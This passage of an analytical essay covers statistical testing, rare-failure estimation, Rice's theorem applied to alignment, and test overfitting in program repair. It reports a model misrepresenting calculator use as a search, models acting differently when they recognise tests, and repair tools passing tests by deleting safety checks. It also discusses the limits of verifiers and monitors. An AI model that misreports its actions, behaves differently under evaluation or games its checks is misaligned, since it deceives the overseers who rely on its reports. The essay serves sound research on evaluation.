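Neural networks have too many possible settings for this formula to give a useful bound. One of Gross and colleagues' small networks has H = 2²⁶⁶²⁴⁰ settings, so ln H is about 184,500. Even if the network made no training errors, bounding its true error at 1% would take about 18 million examples, more than the number of possible inputs. For a network with 25 million weights stored at the same precision and a million training images, the formula bounds the gap between training error and true error at about 17, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

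The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every setting of the weights, including those that would let a large network memorize the training data and get nearly everything else wrong. Training evidently tends to find better settings, but the formula doesn't account for that. Theorists can get tighter bounds by favouring simpler networks in advance, for example those with a short description. Language models sometimes have far more training text than weights, which helps tighten the bound, but passages from the same document are not the independent examples the bound assumes. The bound would also usually apply to errors in predicting text rather than to harmful behaviour.

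Held-out tests avoid the problem. If the model is fixed before testers draw the examples, there is only one candidate, so ln H is zero and the bound is again 3/n, whatever the size of the network.

### Conditions for the bound

The figure 3/n holds only if the tests come from the distribution of real use, each test is an independent draw, the oracle is right, the system stays the same, and nobody has used these tests to build or select it. All five conditions are hard to meet for deployed language models.

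An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zeil's *Choosing Tests* gives the example of an accounting program whose use is 85% transactions, 14% balancing accounts and 1% year-end reports. Of 3,000 tests that follow this profile, only about 30 will be year-end reports, so even if every test passes, the failure rate for those reports could still be as high as about 10%. Zeil distinguishes representative tests like these from directed tests, which aim to find faults quickly. Most safety tests of language models are directed. They can find failures that random prompts would miss, but their results do not show how often the model fails in use.

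OpenAI has tried to make testing closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an existing model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared these predictions with the new model's behaviour after release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only the categories for which both methods made predictions.

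For GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would remain as common as it was in the previous model. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulation did not faithfully reproduce the model's working environment, such as its tools. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

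That is encouraging, but it comes from successive versions of one product. Zeil points out that a new system can change how people behave, as when American interstate highways let people live farther from work and then filled up with commuters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model or a new tool. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, expects some unforeseen failures to appear only once models are exposed to the full range of real use. Models that recognize tests may also behave differently in them than they do elsewhere.

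**Independent draws.** Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 results but samples only 30 prompts. If a model always fails on 1% of prompts, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 30 includes none of them. With 3,000 separately drawn prompts, that chance is practically zero. Benchmarks that fill in a template with different names, or take many questions from one source, have a milder form of the same problem.

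The bound assumes a sound oracle. If the oracle catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never recognizes a certain kind of failure, no number of passed tests gives evidence about that kind. False alarms are also a problem. If real failures occur once in a million replies and a grader wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand, there are about a thousand false alarms for each real failure. Williams and colleagues used another language model as the grader, and note that the procedure behind their measured rates may be imperfect. OpenAI adds that detecting some misbehaviour depends on reading a model's written reasoning, which might be less legible in future models.

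A run of passed tests is evidence about the system as it was tested, and later changes can weaken that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix from testing except to run the program for a long time again. Hoare noticed that error rates often rose sharply when a new version came out. A programmer can see which lines a patch changes, whereas further training can change many of a model's weights at once. Companies also change a model's standing instructions and tools. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to instructions and tools make the cause hard to isolate.

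**The tests must not have been used to select the model.** If a developer keeps retraining a model and repeating the same tests until it passes, the developer is choosing among candidates, so the ln H term applies again, and there is usually no good way to calculate it.

### Estimating rare failures

Even when all the conditions hold, direct sampling requires very large samples to measure low failure rates. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

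Small samples can also be misleading about individual prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens partly at random, as deployed models usually do, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, a difference between the models that did not show up in the single-reply test. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

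Ten thousand replies per request is a lot, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They altered the model to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the altered one. A thousand samples from the altered model will contain about 100 such replies. Each is 1,000 times likelier than in the original model, so it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The total is about 0.1 failures in 1,000 samples, or one in 10,000, which matches the original probability. In their experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

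Other methods don't need a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and use its internal activity to repeatedly shift effort towards partly written replies that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where direct sampling is impractical. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. If each of five steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the event has a probability of one in 100,000.

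Testers can also extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each test prompt would draw out a harmful answer, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the fraction that exceed a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Because each forecast rests on ten prompts, it also depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the sample.

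Researchers can check these estimates only where direct measurement is possible. Angell and colleagues compared theirs with 10,000 direct samples per request, which is enough to check a probability of one in a thousand but not one in a billion. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to statistical models of software reliability in 1993. They argued that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at very low ones, and that checking would require the testing the model was meant to replace.

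## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

A tester who sees only a program's outputs can estimate how often it fails. Someone who has the program's text can sometimes prove that it is correct, as Dijkstra did for his program that finds the larger of any two integers. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and determine whether the program meets its specification. Several recent papers apply his theorem to AI, and some draw conclusions that it doesn't support.

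### The theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) is about the set of all outputs that a program can produce. The modern version of the theorem is usually about functions. For any non-trivial property of functions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property.

- A **program** is written in a language that can express any computation, and it runs with unlimited memory.
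- The **function** it computes pairs each input with the program's output. If the program runs forever on some input, the function has no value there.
- A **property of the function** is a behavioural property, such as "returns the larger of its two inputs". "Is under 100 lines long" is not one.
- A property is **non-trivial** if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.
- An algorithm **decides** a property if it always finishes with a correct yes or no.

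### The proof

Suppose that someone has a checker that reads any program and correctly answers whether it returns the larger of two integers for every pair. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T:

```
T(x, y):
    run A on i
    return the larger of x and y
```

T ignores A's output. If A stops on i, T runs its second line and returns the larger number every time. If A runs forever on i, T never returns. So T has the property exactly when A stops on i, and the checker's answer about T would reveal whether A stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

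The same argument works for any other property that a program running forever lacks, with a program that has the property in place of the second line. But some properties, such as "never outputs the password", hold for a program that runs forever without output. For this property, the second line should output the password. T then has the property exactly when A runs forever, so the checker would again solve Turing's problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the general proof in this form. For every non-trivial property, one of the two versions works, because some programs have the property and others lack it, so either kind is available for the second line.

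### No single method for all programs

The theorem concerns a single algorithm that must handle every program. Rice remarked that special methods would exist for particular functions. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes a similar caution in considering whether an algorithm could recognize "intelligent moral machines". Dijkstra's proof about his own program therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

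If a system of axioms and rules never proves anything false, there are some programs for which it can prove neither that they find the larger of two integers nor that they don't. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide the property for every program by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the program in question. Rice's theorem rules this out. There must be infinitely many such programs, because an algorithm could store the answers for a finite list of exceptions. But nobody has to use one of them. A programmer who writes the program and the proof together, as Dijkstra recommended, ends up with a program that has a proof.

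An algorithm can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "unknown". Compilers for many languages reject any program that tries to add a number to a word, even if the faulty line would never run. They reject some harmless programs to catch every error of this kind, and programmers learn to write code that the compiler accepts.

A result in Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, shows what this caution costs. Suppose that a checker always finishes, and that it flags every program that does nothing but output the password. Then for every other behaviour, however safe, the checker must also flag at least one program that behaves that way. To see why, suppose that it flagged no program that correctly finds the larger of two integers. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker expects:

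- If the checker flags it, the program finds the larger of two integers. But the checker flags no program that does this.
- If the checker does not flag it, the program outputs the password. But the checker flags every program that does this.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such checker exists. Programs can obtain their own text by a standard technique. Whether a program passes a cautious checker must therefore depend on how it is written as well as on what it does, much as Dijkstra had concluded about the multiplier.

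A third way around the theorem is to restrict the programs. For programs made only of additions, subtractions and one multiplication, nine tests are enough to determine the whole function. But many restrictions are too weak to help. Rice's last theorem shows that requiring programs to stop on every input is not enough. The program Q from the proof of Howden's theorem, which outputs 1 if another program P stops within n steps, always stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every P, whether Q ever outputs 1. Rice added that it is not enough even to require that the number of repetitions of every loop be fixed before the loop starts.

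Requiring programs to stop makes some questions easy. For example, we can find out whether such a program outputs 1 on input 5 by running it on that input. Questions about infinitely many inputs remain difficult.

### The tester's limit

Rice's theorem limits even a checker that can read the whole program. A tester who sees only outputs faces a more elementary limit, which can be proved without the halting problem. For any finite set of tests that leaves some inputs out, there is a program that stores the right answers to those tests and gives wrong answers on every other input.

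Gumbau Mezquita applies this construction to a system that changes over time. At stage t, the test suite consists of the numbers from 0 to t, and the system is right on all of them but wrong on every number from t + 1 onwards. The system therefore passes every test at every stage, even as the suite grows, while still failing on all the numbers not yet tested.

| | Algorithm that reads the text | Tester who sees only outputs |
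|---|---|---|
| What is impossible | Deciding a non-trivial behavioural property correctly for every program | Proving a program correct from finitely many tests, without assumptions about the other inputs |
| Why | It would solve the halting problem | Some program passes the same tests and fails elsewhere |
| If inputs and running time are bounded | The limit disappears, though the work may take too long | The limit remains unless the tests cover every input |

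The bottom row matters most for neural networks, because a typical network accepts inputs of limited size and does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each.

### Building machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to AI and proposed a way around it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They had set out most of the argument in a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

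They assume that somebody has solved outer alignment by writing a perfect judge function, J(i, o), which returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. They then ask whether a verifier could read any model's code and determine whether J would accept all of its outputs. Their informal proof that it couldn't uses an adversarial model that runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier approves the model, the model gives an unacceptable output, and if the verifier rejects it, the model gives only acceptable ones. The proof shows that no verifier is right about every model, but it gives no reason to think that training would produce a model like the adversary.

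Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems with a guaranteed property from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Developers would begin with a few parts that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it, so every resulting system would have it too.

This works well for halting, because each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. Other properties are harder to preserve. Two programs may each be unable to output the password, but if one outputs the first half and the other outputs the second half, running both reveals all of it. For safety, most of the work would be finding useful operations that preserve the property. Melo and colleagues leave applying this to language models for future work.

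They do give one general construction, a filter around any model M that always halts:

```
o := M(i)
if J(i, o) then output o
else output a stored reply that J accepts for i
```

The proof has two cases, like Dijkstra's. If the first branch runs, J has just accepted o, and if the second runs, J accepts the stored reply. The proof requires nothing of M except that it halts.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge J, and Melo and colleagues agree that defining J is the main difficulty. It is easy to write a judge for "m is the larger of x and y", but nobody has a perfect judge for "this advice is harmless". Existing filters for language models are trained networks, which can be wrong. A judge that checks one output at a time could also accept replies that are harmful only in combination.

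### Is halting enough?

Melo and colleagues write that once the halting of a system is decidable, its other non-trivial properties are decidable too. This is false in general, because Rice's last theorem covers programs that always halt, such as Q.

The claim is true if the network's input has a fixed length of L bits, as it does in their example. An algorithm can then run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each output. If a model chooses its words partly at random, the random numbers count as part of the input.

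For a language model, this is possible only in principle. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so L is about 1,661 bits. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a rough limit for what is tractable. A million processors, each checking a billion inputs per second, would need about 38 years to check 2⁸⁰ inputs, which would cover only prompts shorter than five tokens.

They also propose giving the system a reason to stop. Its utility for reaching state s at time t would be

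U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R is the reward for the state and C is a cost that keeps growing until it exceeds any possible reward. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. It would be one if the system really chose its actions to maximize U. But if U is only the training objective, the model might pursue something else, which is the inner alignment problem over again. Their simpler suggestion, a counter that shuts the system off after a set number of steps, does guarantee halting, whatever the model's objective is.

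### Exact answers about finite networks

Trying every input is the crudest way to verify a finite network. An algorithm that reads the weights can often be much faster, but probably not for every network.

The standard form of the question, called reachability, is whether any input in a permitted range can produce an output in a range defined as bad. This problem is NP-complete for networks whose units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. A proposed "yes" can be checked quickly by running the network on the offending input, but a fast method for always finding the answer would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

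*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer and for simple conditions on the inputs and outputs. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies a step missing from earlier work, a proof that if an offending input exists, there is one with reasonably few digits. Without this step, every offending input might have had too many digits to write down.

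A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Consider a logic puzzle with a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", where the aim is to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. Puzzles like this are NP-complete. To turn one into a network, let each letter be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write relu(z) for the output of one of the network's units when its input is z. For the condition "a or b or not c", add the unit

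relu(c − a − b).

Among inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the condition, and 0 in all other cases. To rule out in-between values, add for each letter x the term

x − relu(2x − 1).

This term equals x up to one half and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of these terms, none of which is negative, so it can be 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A network for a puzzle with 100 letters and 400 conditions needs only about 600 units, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the letters.

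Like Rice's theorem, NP-completeness concerns a whole class. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm gives the exact answer for every network, but an exact algorithm may still be fast on a particular network, including a trained one. Agarwal notes that exact tools take exponential time in the worst case but are practical for components of moderate size.

### Agents with memory

A language model that reads a limited amount of text and stores its numbers with limited precision is a finite system, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. Agarwal acknowledges this and relies on NP-hardness for such models.

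Agents are different because, as Melo and colleagues point out, a model that always halts can become part of a system that doesn't if a developer puts it in a loop. Turing's idealized computer consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to read and write on. An agent with access to files could act as the table and use the files as its tape. If it followed the rules without error and had unlimited storage, it could run any program. No algorithm could then determine, for every set of starting files, whether the agent would ever output the password. This is true even of one fixed agent, because different files make it run different programs.

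Because real storage is finite, the question is decidable in principle, but a single megabit of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, which is too many to check. A limit on the number of steps helps more, because it bounds how much an agent can read before it has to stop. Developers sometimes make models run longer instead. In one technique that Melo and colleagues describe, the software suppresses a reasoning model's attempt to stop and adds the word "Wait" so that the model keeps thinking.

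A step limit does not make the agent safe, because the agent could do something harmful in its first step. Melo and colleagues also say that halting makes it possible for an algorithm to decide whether an agent is aligned, but that the agent might turn out not to be.

### Two impossibility arguments from 2026

Agarwal's central claim is that no verifier can be all three of sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never refuses an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system). The first of two theorems derives this from NP-hardness for ordinary networks, assuming P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program. As before, a verifier can avoid this limit by giving up completeness and sometimes answering "unknown".

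The second theorem is meant to be an independent barrier that no amount of computing power would remove. Its proof generalizes the black-box argument about two classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06, which finitely many queries may fail to tell apart. In that example, a classifier is aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, while the proof assumes that the verifier uses only the system's outputs. A verifier that can read the threshold can always classify the system correctly with a single comparison.

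So the second theorem limits testers but not verifiers that use the weights. The trilemma still holds, since the first theorem is enough to establish it. But Agarwal's claim that the barrier would remain even if P equaled NP fails, because in that case an algorithm that read the weights could be sound, complete and fast for exact questions about bounded networks.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units. Its output had to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast method that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the output could certify up to 49% of this region, but was inconclusive for 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it is better evidence about that one method, because this network can be checked exactly. Thirty-two units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network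 is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner. A computer could check all the corners almost instantly.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a broader argument, partly in reply to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that exhaustive search can verify one fixed finite system, but objects that a general AI system modifies itself, so its safety has to hold for every finite configuration it might become. He uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof uses a statement that describes a program's run from start to stop. Some finite structure satisfies that statement exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could decide such questions would solve the halting problem.

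Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no limit on the size of the structures. A system confined to one computer has a finite number of states, however often it rewrites its code, so an exhaustive search could in principle cover them all. The objection applies only if the system can keep acquiring memory without limit. Even then, the theorem rules out only a single method that decides every statement. A particular statement may still have an easy proof that covers every size, just as Dijkstra's argument works for integers of any length.

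In the second half of his paper, Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. He proves that for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its successor has the same safety status (safe or unsafe). He concludes that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be.

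His own example of a rule is a counterexample to that conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule produces a successor that runs forever on every input except 0. The successor is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly decides whether it is safe. The undecidable question in this example is whether the original program was safe.

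The conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and its successor will treat input 0 the way the program now treats input 1. Knowing that the program is safe today doesn't help us decide whether its successor will be safe, because a program that outputs 1 on input 0 could do anything on input 1, including run forever.

However, designers may be able to choose the rule. They could reject any change the system proposes without a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option but objects that the system would have to forgo safe changes whose proofs were too complex. This is a real drawback, though a usual one for a checker that can answer "unknown".

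He also argues that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A weaker supervisor, he says, can inspect only a limited part of the system's behaviour, so some violation could always escape it. But under his definition, a weaker supervisor's verdict depends only on the system's outputs for a limited set of inputs, which makes it a tester. A simple proof checker is not limited in this way. It could confirm each step of Dijkstra's argument, which covers infinitely many pairs of integers, without running his program.

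### Properties of how a program works

Melo and colleagues define inner alignment as whether J would accept all of a model's outputs. This makes it a behavioural property, as Rice's theorem requires. Hubinger and colleagues use the term to describe which objective a model pursues. Two models could give the same output on every input while pursuing different objectives, so a model's objective is an internal property, which the classical theorem does not cover.

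Melo and colleagues also list "does this AI ever reach a certain internal state?" among the questions that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. The theorem doesn't apply to this question, because programs that compute the same function can pass through different states. The question is undecidable for programs in general, but showing this takes a separate proof, which constructs a program that runs program A on input i and enters the state only after that run halts.

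Other internal questions are decidable. One example, from Harvey Mudd College lecture slides, is whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. A machine that stays within 500 cells has only finitely many configurations, so an algorithm can run it until it stops, exceeds the limit or repeats a configuration. If it repeats one, it will loop forever without exceeding the limit.

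Computer scientists have extended Rice's theorem to some internal properties, and Baldan and colleagues describe two earlier extensions. Asperti showed that the theorem also holds for properties that depend on the function a program computes and how quickly its running time grows with the size of the input. Moyen and Simonsen showed that a property can be undecidable even if it doesn't depend only on the function. It is undecidable if every program computing one particular function has it and every program computing a second function lacks it, even if it varies among programs that compute the same function in all other cases.

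Baldan and colleagues' theorem covers many more internal properties, provided that they meet two conditions. Roughly, fixing some of a program's inputs must preserve the property in a predictable way, and some interpreter (a program that runs other programs) must preserve it as well. The theorem implies, for example, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists in time proportional to n log n, the speed of the best general sorting methods. But the theorem does not apply to the number of different variables a program uses during a run, because that property fails the first condition.

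It is unclear whether "pursues objective X" would meet these conditions. Nobody has defined this property precisely enough to check, and to apply the condition about interpreters, someone would have to decide whether a program that simulates a model step by step also pursues the model's objective. Until someone settles such questions, these theorems neither establish nor rule out a general method for reading a model's objective from its weights.

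## Programs and models fitted to their tests

How often a wrong program passes its tests in practice depends largely on where the program came from, and especially on whether a search used the tests to choose it. Rice's theorem does not give this frequency.

### Lookup tables

For the three tests of finding the larger of two integers, a program that just stores the answers looks like this:

```
if (x, y) = (3, 5) then m := 5
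if (x, y) = (5, 3) then m := 5
if (x, y) = (4, 4) then m := 4
otherwise m := 0
```

The program is wrong for almost every other pair. No programmer who understood the task would write it, but a search that only counts passed tests ranks it equal to Dijkstra's program, because both pass all three.

A lookup table can still pass a longer test suite, but it needs more space to do so. An entry that stores two 32-bit integers and their 32-bit answer takes 96 bits, so a table for 1,000 tests takes 96,000 bits, while Dijkstra's program stays the same length. A 10,000-bit program that passed all 1,000 tests would have to use some pattern in the answers, though perhaps not the right one.

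The same reasoning shows that some trained networks are not lookup tables. The weights in one of Gross and colleagues' small networks take up 266,240 bits, enough to store about 44,000 six-bit answers. But the network is right on nearly all of its 16.8 million possible inputs, so it can't have memorized the answers. Larger networks often have room to memorize much of their training data, so this argument can't rule out that they did.

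### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a search covers one correct program and 2²⁰ wrong ones, or about a million. Each wrong program has an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests. The expected number of wrong programs that pass all ten is

2²⁰ × (1/2)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If the search returns one of the passing programs at random, the chance that it is the correct one is only about 0.1%.

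Now suppose a programmer writes a single program and gets such programs right half the time. If the program passes the same ten tests, the chance that it is correct rises from 50% to 99.9%. The test results are the same as in the search, but the final probability is higher because the program had a one in two chance of being correct before testing, compared with one in a million for each candidate in the search.

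More tests can make up for a large search. After 30 tests, the expected number of wrong programs still passing is 1/1,024, so the program the search returns is almost certainly correct.

However, this assumes that wrong programs fail often. If each one failed on just 1% of inputs, about 948,000 of them would pass ten tests, and it would take about 1,380 tests to reduce the expected number to one. Tests quickly remove programs that fail often, so the wrong programs that remain tend to be those with faults the tests rarely trigger.

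### GenProg and Kali

Software engineers have built searches like this to repair faulty programs automatically. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, describes the best-known example, GenProg. GenProg starts with a program that fails at least one of its tests. It makes random changes to the code, concentrating on statements that run during the failing tests. Each change either deletes code or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg scores each altered version by a weighted count of the tests it passes, then makes the next generation by mutating and recombining versions, favouring those with higher scores. It stops when a version passes every test or when time runs out.

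Automated program repair is probably the closest thing in ordinary software to score-only training. The number of passed tests corresponds to the loss, and the search for a patch corresponds to the base optimizer. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs for $8 each.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches. They also examined two related tools, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE (which searches in a fixed order). They called a patch "plausible" if the patched program gave the right output on every test in the suite, and checked whether each plausible patch fixed the defect.

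| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Only 110 of GenProg's 414 reported patches were plausible, meaning that they passed their own tests. The main problem was the oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong, and did not compare the output with the right answer.

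The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore break the script that tested it. If a memory error crashed the script, GenProg counted the test as a pass.

The plausible patches were mostly wrong as well. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality. In several cases, the original defect was a safety check that sometimes wrongly stopped the program. The test suite included an input that the check wrongly stopped but none that it should have stopped, so the program passed every test with the check deleted. In libtiff, deleting the check reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code.

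Qi and colleagues built a much simpler tool, Kali, to see how much GenProg's search contributed. Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, so it did at least as well as the other tools. Its patches were still of some use to developers, because they often pointed to the exact line that needed to change.

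An earlier study had concluded that people could maintain GenProg's patches with less effort than human-written ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that this finding is less surprising given that most of the patches just delete functionality.

GenProg's score gave its search very little guidance. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so the score couldn't reward partial progress toward a fix, and the search was close to random. RSRepair's developers reported that their random search found patches faster than GenProg. Gradient descent gets more guidance because a loss can fall a little at a time, so it is much better at finding solutions with good scores, including wrong ones.

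Qi and colleagues also checked whether stronger tests would help. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for two defects. After they added two more tests to catch these, GenProg produced no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. A later system, SPR, searched a space with correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's space. Testing can't find a correct patch that isn't among the candidates. Another system, Prophet, learned from successful human patches what good ones tend to look like, and used this to decide which candidates to try first. It produced correct patches for 14 defects, so information beyond the tests made a big difference.

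This case is limited evidence about training. All these numbers come from one collection of defects, 36 of which were deliberate changes to a program's behaviour rather than bugs. The test suites also barely exercised the features that contained the defects, and Qi and colleagues did not expect deletion to work so well against more thorough suites. Neural networks also usually train on far more examples than GenProg had tests.

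### Repairing student programs

Checking patches by hand is slow. Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, measured the problem automatically. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory course and gave each program two test suites. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements. A tool generated the other by analysing a correct solution and producing inputs to exercise every branch of it. A repair tool could use one suite to build a patch, and the other then served as held-out tests.

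This setup can measure test overfitting, in which a program passes the tests used to build or select it but fails others of the same kind. GenProg's median patch passed every test it was built on but only 75% of the held-out tests. TrpAutoRepair, later renamed RSRepair, had the same median. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

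One of the assignments was to find the median of three integers, and one student's program failed only one of the six generated tests:

| Input | Right answer | Student's program |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Pass |
| (2, 0, 1) | 1 | Fail |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | Pass |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | Pass |
| (0, 2, 1) | 1 | Pass |
| (0, 2, 3) | 2 | Pass |

One of GenProg's patches added a rule that, with a few exceptions, returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This is right for (2, 0, 1), the only test in the suite whose second number is smaller than its first, so the patched program passed all six tests. But given (6, 2, 8), it returns 8 instead of 6. The student's original program failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version failed two.

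With a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that returns the third number when neither of the others is the median. This version is correct for any three integers. Both patches scored six out of six, so the score did not favor the correct one.

Patches built using more of the instructor's tests passed more of the held-out tests, and the instructor's tests produced much better patches than generated tests did. Running several patches of the same program and taking the majority answer helped very little, because the patches were too similar.

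The students also overfitted. A grading system told them how many tests their programs passed, without revealing the tests, and their grades depended on that number. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools' patches on held-out tests, although the students, unlike the tools, could read the assignment. The students were beginners and the programs were very short, so the comparison may not hold for professional developers.

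Semantics-based repair tools also overfit, as Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*. These tools work out from the tests what value a faulty expression should have, then construct an expression that provably has that value. The proof is sound, but it only establishes that the patch agrees with the tests. For example, if a test requires the output 1 when x is 1 and y is 2, both "x" and "y − x" satisfy it, even if only one is correct.

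### Patches by language models

A language model can read both the bug report and the code, so it has information about the developers' intention that GenProg lacked. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, late 2025) investigated whether test overfitting was still a problem for such models, using 449 tasks from real Python projects. For each task, a system based on a language model wrote a patch, and a separate system wrote a test from the bug report. The project's own tests remained hidden.

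| | Patches that pass the model-written test | Of these, fail the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Before refinement, these tests had not influenced the patches, because the two systems worked separately. The 21.8% and 33.0% therefore measure how often a model-written test accepts a patch that the hidden tests reject, and they mainly reflect weak tests.

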